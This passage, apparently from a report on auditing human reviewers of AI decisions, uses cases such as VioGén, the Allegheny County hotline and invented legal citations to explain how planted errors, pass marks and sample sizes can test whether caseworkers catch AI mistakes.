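*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, concludes that an algorithm is in effect making the decision because officers left the risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. That may be right, but the figure would be the same if the software had been right in those cases and the officers had corrected the rest. The officers also influence the risk level before they review it. An officer who fears for a victim might record a doubtful answer in the way that raises the risk level, and this would not appear in the log as an override.

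The case files could help separate these explanations. An auditor could pick out files with a low computed level despite an obvious warning sign, such as a recent threat with a weapon. If officers kept the low level in 95% of those cases too, their review would be much harder to defend. Eticas could not make this comparison. Eticas (2024) reports that the group offered the interior ministry a free, confidential internal audit from 2018 onwards, but the offer never led to one. The group then worked from outside, partly by interviewing women who had used the system.

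In Poland, clerks rarely changed the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people, although many job centres considered the profiles useless. From 2014, the software sorted people into three profiles according to their answers to a questionnaire. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, 2% of them were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The profile decided what help a person could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal.

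An official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* found that 44% of local job centres thought profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The government later decided to abolish it. Staff with such views probably did not trust the system blindly. HIIG explains the lack of profile changes more simply: the rules made it difficult to move someone to another profile.

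Asking the Polish clerks what happened when they tried to change a profile would have been better than sending them on a course about automation bias, as an auditor who saw only their override rate might have done. The housing office could test for the same problem by waiving the paperwork for rejections for a month. If Falk's overrides rose sharply and most of the extra ones were correct, she had been noticing errors that she did not think worth reporting.

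### Differences between reviewers and over time

Comparing reviewers is more informative if they receive drafts at random from the same queue, because about the same share of each person's drafts will then contain AI errors. Suppose a colleague of Falk's also handled 3,600 drafts in the quarter and changed 216 of them, or 6%, compared with Falk's 2%. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap. The colleague must be catching more errors, raising more false alarms, or both.

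The auditor can then count how many of the drafts the colleague changed were actually wrong. If 180 of the 216 were, the AI errs in at least 5% of that colleague's drafts, and presumably in about 5% of Falk's. Since Falk changed only 2% of hers, she must have missed most of the errors in her drafts, even if all her changes were right. This calculation needs no planted errors. It would fail if the office sent complicated applications to the colleague, so the auditor has to check how the software allocates the drafts.

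Similar approval rates do not prove that everyone is reviewing well. If all twelve caseworkers in an office approve 99.9% of the drafts, it may be because the AI is excellent or because they have all stopped reading. Counts of completed work are even less useful. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. The gap between the doctor with 121,000 denials in two months and the one with 63,000 could simply reflect how the company divided the work.

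Override rates often change after an office introduces an AI system. If Falk changed 5% of the drafts in her first month and 2% a year later, the AI may have improved, or she may have come to rely on it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, these people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users still notice failures after repeated exposure. An auditor who has only the records could have someone re-decide a random sample of drafts from both periods to see whether the AI's error rate had also fallen.

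### What later outcomes reveal

Records of appeals, complaints and later events are better evidence of which decisions were correct than review records are, because they contain information the reviewer did not have. But they usually cover only some decisions, and those are rarely a random sample.

Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee chair had written to the company about its denials. The chair cited a different group of cases, refusals to approve care in advance, in which about 80% of appealed denials were overturned. The chair suggested that if the figures were similar for PxDx, patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover.

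Suppose both figures did apply to PxDx. Of every 100 denials, patients would appeal five and win four. Nobody would re-examine the other 95, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 4% and 99%. Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the share below 80%, but the records do not show how far below. A former Cigna executive said many patients grumble and pay.

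Risk predictions are also hard to check against outcomes, because the reviewer's decision can change the outcome. According to interior ministry figures in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), about 14% of the women whom VioGén rated at low risk reported being harmed again, as did 8% of those it rated at negligible risk. These figures do not measure VioGén's error rate or how well officers reviewed its scores. A woman correctly rated at low risk can still be harmed. If an officer rightly raises a woman's risk level, the extra protection may prevent the next attack, and the decision will then look like a false alarm in the records.

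Comparing women to whom the software had assigned the same risk level would be more useful. If those whose level an officer then raised were attacked more often than the rest despite the extra protection, the officers were evidently recognising danger that the software had missed. If they were attacked less often, either the protection had worked or the officers had raised the level for the wrong women.

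The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after questions about how well it worked. Outcomes can justify changing a system even if they do not show whether the software or the officers were at fault.

Social media companies collect outcome data on a much larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not leave them to software alone. The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can confirm from the complaint files that staff took part, and can count how many moderation decisions were reversed. To find out how many errors the staff missed, the auditor would still have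 to re-decide a sample of the complaints they rejected, and preferably some posts that nobody complained about.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

The main real-world evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from a software fault in Pennsylvania. Call workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, calculated from public records such as earlier contact with the welfare system and criminal history. If the score for the estimated risk that a child will have to be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool also shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

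Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong data, because database queries had returned zeros where families had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with the scores displayed. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because the workers had no choice about those. This left 11,802 calls.

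If the workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whether the score was right or wrong. They did not. The difference was especially clear for displayed scores between 11 and 15:

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Calls investigated | Investigated cases in which the county then provided services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
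| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column does not depend on the tool, because a social worker visited each family and decided whether it needed help. The additional investigations were therefore not just the result of indiscriminate caution.

When a call should have carried the flag, the workers also investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. They were less successful with scores that were too high, investigating 57% of the calls flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged calls.

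The workers did take the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71% of the calls it flagged. This matters because workers who ignored the scores would also have been unaffected by the wrong ones.

A later analysis makes the result look a little less impressive. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression to compare calls with the same correct score, controlling for month, allegation type and the worker who took the call. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than when it was correct. If the workers had only been compensating for the fault, the odds should have been about equal. The affected calls were probably more serious in ways that even the correct score did not capture. They also confirmed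 that the fault was not random, since they could partly predict from the case data which scores would be wrong.

They also found weak evidence of automation bias. Workers seemed more likely to investigate calls with a mistaken flag than comparable calls without one, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. But there were only 41 such calls, and neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

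The study does not give a hit rate. The recalculated score is another prediction rather than the right answer, and most of the wrong scores were only slightly off. The decisions also do not prove that anyone recognised a particular score as wrong. A worker may have heard something alarming on the phone and given it more weight than the score. This makes no difference to the child, but it matters to the organisation, because workers can make good decisions on individual calls without reporting that the software is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

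Several features of the job probably helped. The workers had information from the call and could look up the family's records in the county's system, where the missing history was still correct. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could also overrule the score, although a flag made this harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

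The tool also gave workers a score without reasons. That may have kept them reading the original records, which a convincing summary might have discouraged. Falk shares most of the workers' other advantages, but her AI gives her a finished decision with reasons, so the Pennsylvania result may overstate how well she would do.

The researchers were also lucky that the county disclosed the fault, had kept a record of the displayed scores, and knew what investigators had later found in each family. An office can prepare for such an opportunity by storing every AI output exactly as the reviewer saw it. If the supplier of the housing software corrects a fault in how it reads wages, the office can run last year's applications through the new version, pick out the drafts that change, and check what Falk did with the originals. This would be a fully blind test, because nobody knew at the time that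 Falk's reviews would be used this way.

### Investigations of failures

Lawyers must check that the cases they cite exist, so a court filing with invented cases is a clear failure of human review. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at a second law firm, who used it in the brief without knowing that it came from AI. In a May 2025 order, Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to deal with the matter, found that about nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were incorrect. At least two of the cases did not exist, and nobody at either firm had checked the citations.

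Wilner asked about two of the citations. The lawyers removed those and refiled the brief with other AI errors still in it. He wrote that the invented authorities had at first persuaded him, and that he had nearly relied on them in an order.

Also in 2025, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee of about A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report. As the Associated Press reported that October, the report contained references to academic works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors, which neither the firm nor the department that published the report had caught. One of the references was to a book he had never heard of, supposedly written by a professor at his university. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative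 AI model.

These cases prove that a fabricated citation can get past a professional's review, but they don't show how often reviewers catch such errors. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many errors lawyers caught before filing. Hardly anyone records this, and no court writes an order about an invented case that a lawyer found and deleted.

The number of public failures depends heavily on the volume of work. Suppose AI systems err in 2% of their drafts and one in 50 missed errors becomes public. An agency that handles a million drafts a year and catches 95% of the errors would miss 1,000, and 20 would become public. An office that handles 3,600 drafts a year and catches only 20% would miss about 58, and about one would become public. Newspaper readers would think the agency was worse at catching errors.

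Invented citations are probably overrepresented among known failures, because an opposing lawyer or a judge can look up a citation in minutes and has a good reason to do so. A family whose application is wrongly refused, by contrast, may never learn that the office misread its wages.

Failures can be hard to interpret when the AI's output is a prediction. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom the VioGén algorithm rated at low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating, she went home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her death does not by itself establish that an attentive officer would have raised the risk level. An investigator would have to find out what she had told the police, what else was in the file, and whether officers with the same information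 would have judged the danger differently.

An investigation can often explain a failure better than statistics can. Wilner took sworn statements and obtained the AI-written outline, which let him establish that the lawyers had not checked the cited cases, rather than that they had checked and been deceived. This finding suggests making one named person responsible for opening every cited case. Investigators need access to what the reviewers saw and did to reach such an explanation, and they must publish it for others to learn from it.

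Accounts conflict about the role of AI in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports cited by Newsweek blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026.

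## How an auditor can test reviewers, step by step

Suppose Irene Falk is one of ten caseworkers in the housing office, each checking about sixty AI drafts a day, and the city's auditor wants to know whether they catch the errors that would hurt applicants. These figures are invented, but the setting is realistic. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that Michigan uses AI in its decisions on food assistance. In 2013 the state automated the review of unemployment claims, and within two years that system had led to misrepresentation charges against more than 40,000 people, many of them innocent.

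### Choosing and building the errors

The auditor first works with caseworkers and people who handle appeals to list the errors that would do harm. In the housing office, the list has four types of error. The AI may count a back payment as monthly income and refuse support. It may overlook an eviction date, so that an urgent application waits in the ordinary queue. It may leave out a child, which makes the payment too small. It may also misread the rent by a few euros.

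For each type, the auditor collects real errors from successful appeals, from drafts that reviewers corrected, and from a random sample of old drafts whose cases someone has decided afresh. The random sample matters most, because appeals and corrections contain only errors that somebody noticed. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) similarly based 770 test questions for caseworkers partly on federal records of errors in food assistance cases, and two experts confirmed each answer.

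The auditor will rarely have enough real errors of the dangerous types, so they also have to create some. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, gives a sensible method: establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified original, and introducing one known change. Here, the auditor takes an old application with a correct draft and introduces one error into the draft, leaving the application unchanged. The auditor can give the unaltered version to another reviewer as a correct output.

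Built errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If the caseworkers miss 40% of the real back payments and 20% of the built ones, the ratio is 2. Ghanem takes a ratio above 1 to mean that the checker tends to fail where the AI fails, but it could also mean that the auditor built easy errors. Either way, the office should rely on the score for the real errors.

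The auditor should also consider how hard the planted errors are to find. According to AFGROW, an engineering website on crack growth, cracks that an inspector is almost certain to find, or almost certain to miss, reveal very little about the inspector's ability. Similarly, a back payment labelled "BACK PAYMENT" on page one is too easy to find to reveal much about a reviewer. To learn when reviewers start to miss errors, the auditor should vary the label and the page. To prove a particular hit rate, it is better to plant errors as hard as the hardest ones reviewers must catch, since a perfect score on easy errors doesn't show that reviewers can find hard ones.

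### Settling the answer key

The office's past decisions make a poor answer key. Worledge and colleagues tested reviewers of debt cases in Los Angeles, where court attorneys have about four minutes per case. In a random sample of about ninety requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The researchers therefore had three trained law students assess each case independently and used the majority answer on each requirement as the answer key.

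The auditor can ask three experienced caseworkers from another city to decide each application from the file, without seeing the draft. If they disagree about an application, the auditor should leave it out of the score, because a reviewer who "misses" an error in it may agree with one of the caseworkers.

### Setting the pass marks

The office should set its pass marks before the test, or it will be tempted to fit them to the results. An older PCAOB rule on sampling, since replaced by *AS 2315*, based the sample size on the failure rate the auditor can tolerate, the likely failure rate, and the acceptable risk of trusting a control too much. A test of reviewers needs the same three inputs.

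If the AI makes an error in a share e of its drafts and the office can tolerate it in a share t after review, the reviewers need a hit rate of at least:

h = 1 − t/e

Management has to choose the tolerance t, because this is a decision about how much harm to accept. A tolerance of zero would require a hit rate of 100%, which no test can demonstrate. The auditor can estimate e from the random sample of old drafts.

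| Error type | AI errors per 100,000 drafts | Errors tolerated after review | Required hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked eviction date | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Back payment counted as income | 500 | 50 | 90% |
| Child left out | 400 | 160 | 60% |
| Rent slightly wrong | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The marks depend on the AI as well as on the reviewers. If a new version misread twice as many back payments, the required hit rate for those errors would rise from 90% to 95%, and a review that was good enough before might no longer be.

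The office also needs a limit on false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the ten caseworkers would wrongly reject about 350 drafts a quarter. Each rejection takes forty minutes of paperwork, so these would add about 235 hours.

### How many errors to plant

NASA faces the same question with inspectors who look for cracks in spacecraft parts. According to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), NASA wants 95% confidence that a particular inspector using a particular method finds at least 90% of cracks of a given size. One accepted test requires at least 29 specimens with such cracks.

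An inspector with a true hit rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance (0.9 to the power of 29) of finding 29 cracks in a row. Finding all 29 is therefore good evidence that the inspector's true hit rate is above 90%. To show a hit rate above 95% in the same way, an inspector must find 59 out of 59.

This test is demanding. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. The auditor can allow one miss, but then has to plant 46 errors to support the same conclusion. A reviewer who fails may still be good enough, so the auditor should distinguish between evidence that the reviewer is below the required detection rate and a lack of evidence that they are above it.

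The uncertainty is wide when reviewers miss some of the planted errors. If the caseworkers catch 24 of 30, their estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%.

The auditor in the example plants six errors for each of the ten caseworkers, three in back payments and one of each other type. Suppose the caseworkers catch 48 of the 60. That is 80%, with an interval from about 68% to 89% if the 60 results are treated as independent. But if some caseworkers are generally better than others, a second result from Falk adds less information than a first result from someone new.

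The usual correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of results per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. With six results per person and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2, so the 60 results carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval widens to 61–92%. Planting more errors per person adds little information. With 60 each, the 600 results would carry about as much information as 47 independent ones.

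This correction applies when the conclusions should also hold for next year's recruits or the city's other offices. If the auditor wants to know only about these ten reviewers, and all ten took part equally, the 60 results can count in full. In both cases, the auditor should use 60 different files, because if every reviewer received the same six, the result would depend on how hard those six happened to be.

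Six errors are far too few to judge one caseworker. Even if Falk catches all six, the auditor can be 95% confident only that her hit rate is above about 61%. To judge her fairly, the auditor would have to collect results over many months.

### Running the test

The auditor spreads the test over two weeks, during which each caseworker handles about 600 drafts. Along with the six wrong drafts, each caseworker receives six old drafts that the experts have confirmed as correct. These twelve drafts make up 2% of the queue and take about 84 minutes per person, or 14 hours for the whole office.

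The correct drafts let the auditor count false alarms, and they stop a caseworker who recognises an old application from assuming the draft is wrong. But sixty correct drafts give only a rough false alarm rate. Three wrong rejections would give a rate of 5%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 14%, and showing a rate below 1% would take 299 correct drafts with no false alarms. For a better estimate, the auditor can re-decide the ordinary drafts that caseworkers overrode during the two weeks. At an override rate of 2%, that is about 120 files out of 6,000.

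The test has to keep the reviewers' normal working conditions, including the quota, the screen and the paperwork that may discourage rejections. Worledge and colleagues gave their student reviewers ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which court staff do not have. They acknowledge that this probably made the students without AI better than the court. An office that relaxes the quota for a test would similarly overstate how well its reviewers perform.

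To keep the test blind, the auditor changes names and dates so old applications look new, and makes sure no caseworker receives a file they previously decided. The office should tell its staff that it sometimes plants errors, but not when. Only the auditor and one software administrator need to know which drafts are planted.

The software must block each planted draft before it leads to a letter or a payment, and exclude it from the office's statistics and any data the supplier uses to train the AI. The auditor tests the block on a few harmless drafts beforehand, and checks every evening that all planted drafts are accounted for.

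### Scoring the results

Besides hits, misses and false alarms, the auditor records escalations, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends. In the housing office, an escalation counts as a catch if the caseworker names the problem.

| Error type | Required hit rate | Planted errors caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked eviction date | 95% | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
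| Back payment counted as income | 90% | 24 of 30 | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| Child left out | 60% | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| Rent slightly wrong | 50% | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| All types | | 48 of 60 | 80% | |

The office would have passed with a single pass mark of 80%, even though its caseworkers overlooked most of the families about to lose their homes. Ten planted eviction dates were enough to rule out a hit rate of 95%, though too few to confirm one even if reviewers had caught all ten. The result for back payments is less clear. Reviewers with a true hit rate of 90% would catch 24 or fewer out of 30 about 7% of the time, so the office has not shown that it meets the 90% mark and probably does not.

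Real reviewers can be uneven in the same way. In the debt cases, students without AI rejected 86% of the cases with minor defects, but only 61% of those where the creditor asked for too much money. Only 18 cases had this second problem, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A catch helps the family only if the decision changes, so the auditor follows each rejected draft to the point where the software holds it back. A caseworker may have corrected the income but the software did not recalculate the payment, or a supervisor may have sent the draft back unchanged. If either happened to three of the 24 back payments that reviewers caught, only 21 of the 30 families would have received the right decision, an effective rate of 70%.

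### Testing the same people without the AI

The caseworkers may have missed six of ten eviction dates because they do not know what to look for in a landlord's letter, or because they trust the draft too much. To tell these causes apart, the auditor gives the caseworkers the same applications without the drafts and counts how many they decide correctly.

No caseworker should see the same application twice, so each file that Falk received with a wrong draft goes to a colleague without any draft, and Falk gets files that colleagues received with wrong drafts. The companion test should also be blind, because caseworkers who know they are being watched might do better for that reason alone. To keep it blind, the office can switch the AI off for a few mornings and mix the test files with new applications. If a decision from scratch takes 25 minutes, sixty files will take about 25 hours.

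Gosciak and colleagues ran an experiment with this structure. They asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities to each answer 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Thirty-one caseworkers answered alone, and the other 94 saw suggestions from a chatbot, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Questions | Correct without AI | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Correct with a right suggestion |
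|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |

On easy questions, most caseworkers knew the answer, but many abandoned it when the chatbot suggested a different one, which is over-reliance. On hard questions, most would have been wrong anyway, so warning them not to trust the chatbot would have helped little. The 75% is probably somewhat too high, because the comparison includes only four easy questions and the researchers classed questions as easy when the caseworkers without AI did well on them. Asking the caseworkers for their opinions could not have replaced the test, because their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy.

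For each error type, the two scores can combine in four ways:

| Score without the AI | Score with wrong drafts | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The caseworkers know the rule and check the draft | Confirm that false alarms are low, and test again on schedule |
| High | Low | Over-reliance | Change the workload, the screen or the order of work |
| Low | Low | Lack of skill or information | Train the caseworkers, give them the missing information, or pass these cases to specialists |
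| Low | High | The draft gives the error away, or the caseworkers reject too much | Look for oddities in the planted drafts, and check the false alarm rate |

The last combination can occur in a sound test, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. For example, the draft may quote the line of a bank statement that contradicts it.

Suppose all ten caseworkers find the eviction date without a draft, compared with four out of ten with one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in a hundred tests, so over-reliance is the likely cause. For back payments, they decide 25 of 30 cases correctly without the AI and 24 of 30 with a wrong draft, which suggests that some do not recognise back payments at all. But the difference is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so over-reliance may still play a part.

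If both scores are low, the office should check that the screen shows the necessary documents before it pays for training.

### When to test again, and who should do it

There is no established interval for repeating such tests, and Langer and colleagues list it among the open questions. One full test a year, plus one planted error per caseworker each month, would be a reasonable start. The monthly errors would give the office 120 results a year, enough to notice a large decline in detection before the next full test.

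Some changes should lead to a new test straight away, including changes in workload and key personnel, which the PCAOB counts among the risks to a control. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model, its supplier or its training changes. The EDPS wants institutions to re-evaluate oversight when the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete. For the housing office, such changes include a new version of the drafting software, an increase in the quota from 60 drafts to 80, and new caseworkers. The office should not count a new caseworker's approvals as a check until that person has taken a test.

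A change in the law should also trigger a new test, even if the software and staff stay the same. If the city changes how it treats back payments, both the AI and the caseworkers may keep applying the old rule.

The test should also be hard to predict. Paragraph .61 of AS 2201 requires auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of their testing from year to year. If the housing office tested every March with misread wages, its caseworkers would soon learn to check bank statements more carefully that month. It could instead test during the December rush one year and after the summer holidays the next, changing the type and number of errors. Ghanem advises treating the test material as sensitive and rotating it, since anyone who learns its contents can prepare for the test.

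Whoever runs the test should be both competent and objective, since the PCAOB tells auditors not to rely on people who lack either quality. Falk's manager knows the work but looks bad if the office fails, and the software supplier has a contract to protect. The city's internal auditors are a better choice, with caseworkers from another city to settle the answer key. The EDPS checklist also includes an independent third-party audit, which costs more but is worth considering when the internal auditors report to the official who bought the AI.

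The auditor should write down the test plan before starting. The ICO's *Human review* guidance calls for a documented plan that gives the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. A written plan also makes it harder for the audited office to explain away a bad result.

### After a failed test

The first step is to find the applicants affected by errors that reviewers have already missed. The ten caseworkers handle 36,000 drafts a quarter. At the estimated error rates, about 36 of these drafts overlook an eviction date and 180 misread a back payment. If the caseworkers miss 60% of the first error and 20% of the second, about 22 urgent cases and 36 misread back payments go uncorrected every quarter. The office can search approved applications for eviction letters and unusually large deposits, and decide those cases again.

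It cannot dismiss the result on the grounds that no family has complained. Under the PCAOB standard, a deficiency can be severe even if no serious error has got through, because severity depends on whether the control could reasonably be expected to let one through.

Choosing a remedy is harder, because there is little evidence on what works in this field. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in US public benefits, finds that research does not yet show which forms of oversight suit benefits decisions or what training reviewers need. It advises agencies to monitor whatever they choose. The office should treat each remedy as a trial and plant errors again afterwards.

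If the caseworkers cannot read the file in the time they have, they need more. More time does not help those who approve drafts early and move on, and Sydney's passport officers took extra time but were still not clearly better than students. The office could lower the quota for five caseworkers chosen at random and compare them with the others after a month, though with so few people it would notice only a large effect.

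There is stronger evidence for giving reviewers better information. Worledge and colleagues gave some of their students an AI assistant that quoted the relevant lines of the case file. These students rejected 94% of the cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 61% for those without AI, though they still followed some wrong recommendations. The researchers did not test the assistant without its quotations, so we don't know how much the quotations contributed. However, they cite other work in which evidence that people could check reduced over-reliance and free-form explanations increased it. For the housing office, this would mean showing the landlord's letter next to the draft, with the date highlighted. If the AI overlooked the date, it could not highlight it, so a simple search for words such as "eviction" should trigger the display instead.

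Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because people tend to make the same mistakes. Two caseworkers who each catch 80% of the errors independently would together catch 96% if either could stop a draft. In the cancer diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer* (2025), people working alone without AI were right 67.8% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 70.5%. Independent errors would have raised it to 75.6%, so the vote brought only about a third of the expected gain. Letting either person stop a draft also nearly doubles the false alarms.

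The result also depends on when the second person comes in. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used over 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets to simulate an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. This arrangement was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice before deciding.

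This average is misleading for an office that wants to catch errors, because the improvement came from cases where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than people with advice. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the tie-breaker sided with that person only 47% of the time, while people who judged correctly and then received wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. The housing office should therefore have someone senior open the file whenever a caseworker and the AI disagree, rather than let a tie-breaker settle the disagreement by a quick vote.

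An office could also use the AI for fewer cases. Figures from Gosciak and colleagues roughly show where it helps. On easy questions, caseworkers scored 85% with right suggestions, 30% with wrong ones and 75% with none, so the chatbot had to be right more than about 81% of the time to improve on having no chatbot. On hard questions, the threshold was about 17%. An office might therefore keep the AI for complicated rules that its staff do not know well, and remove it where they do well alone and its errors are common. Since all ten caseworkers found the eviction date without a draft, the housing office could have them read the landlord's letter and record any date before the draft appears.

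If none of this raises the hit rate to the required level, the office should stop counting the review as a safeguard against that type of error. Ghanem takes the same view of reviewers who lack the competence, information or time for the task. Caseworkers can go on approving drafts, but the office should assume in its risk assessment that all of the AI's errors of that type reach families. Another control can compensate only if it is precise enough to catch the same errors, as the PCAOB requires of compensating controls. A monthly check of total spending, for example, would not reveal one overlooked eviction. If no such control exists, the office has to either decide these cases by hand, a fallback that the ICO suggests agreeing in advance, or accept that its process is automated and give applicants the legal safeguards that this requires.

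## What a test of reviewers cannot show

Suppose the housing office has its caseworkers read the landlord's letter before the draft appears, and they pass when they retake the test. The city now knows that Irene Falk and her nine colleagues caught enough planted errors during the two weeks of the test. They may still miss too many of the AI's own errors during the rest of the year, even if the auditor ran the test perfectly.

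### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images made of overlapping photographs. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to answer that there was no tool.

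Detection can be even worse for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which targets were uncommon and searches in which about half of the images contained one. People could tell targets from other objects about equally well in both. But their criterion, the strength of suspicion they needed before reporting one, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were uncommon. Radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices in this. If the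 same holds for Falk, she could be as able as before to recognise misread back payments and still let a larger share of them through as the AI makes fewer errors.

The effect is probably smaller in Falk's office than in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, which reminded them how rare the targets were. Falk gets almost no feedback. The smaller studies also reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. All of these experiments were visual searches, whereas Falk has to understand a deposit as well as find it.

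Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty answers that people can correct when given the chance. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. An "undo" button might help Falk with hasty approvals, but not with errors she never noticed because she was thinking about something else.

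Planting errors in a test makes errors more common, which can overstate how many the reviewers normally catch. If an office plants 10 errors in a week of 1,000 outputs that already contain 20 real ones, the share of wrong outputs rises from 2% to about 3%. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion for reporting a target shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in target frequency. At that rate, one extra point would have little effect, but the comparisons all spanned at least 25 points, so they are weak evidence about such a small change.

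The distortion may be larger for a single type of error. The housing office's AI overlooks an eviction date in 0.1% of its drafts, so a caseworker would encounter about 0.6 such errors in two weeks. Planting one more raises the rate to about 0.26%, more than double the usual rate. The players in the game did worst with items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, a range that includes the usual rate but not the test rate. The caseworkers who caught four of ten planted eviction dates may therefore catch a smaller share in an ordinary week.

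Planted items can also improve the search for real ones. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.0% of the targets in an ordinary session. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays. The extra displays doubled the share of displays with a target, from 20% to 40%, a far bigger change than an office would make.

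If this happens at work, reviewers do better during a test than in the weeks around it. The monthly planted errors help because they make test conditions part of ordinary work. The office should also keep tracking false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in them, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which Wolfe's team tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led people to report more targets that were not there.

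### The laboratory and the clinic

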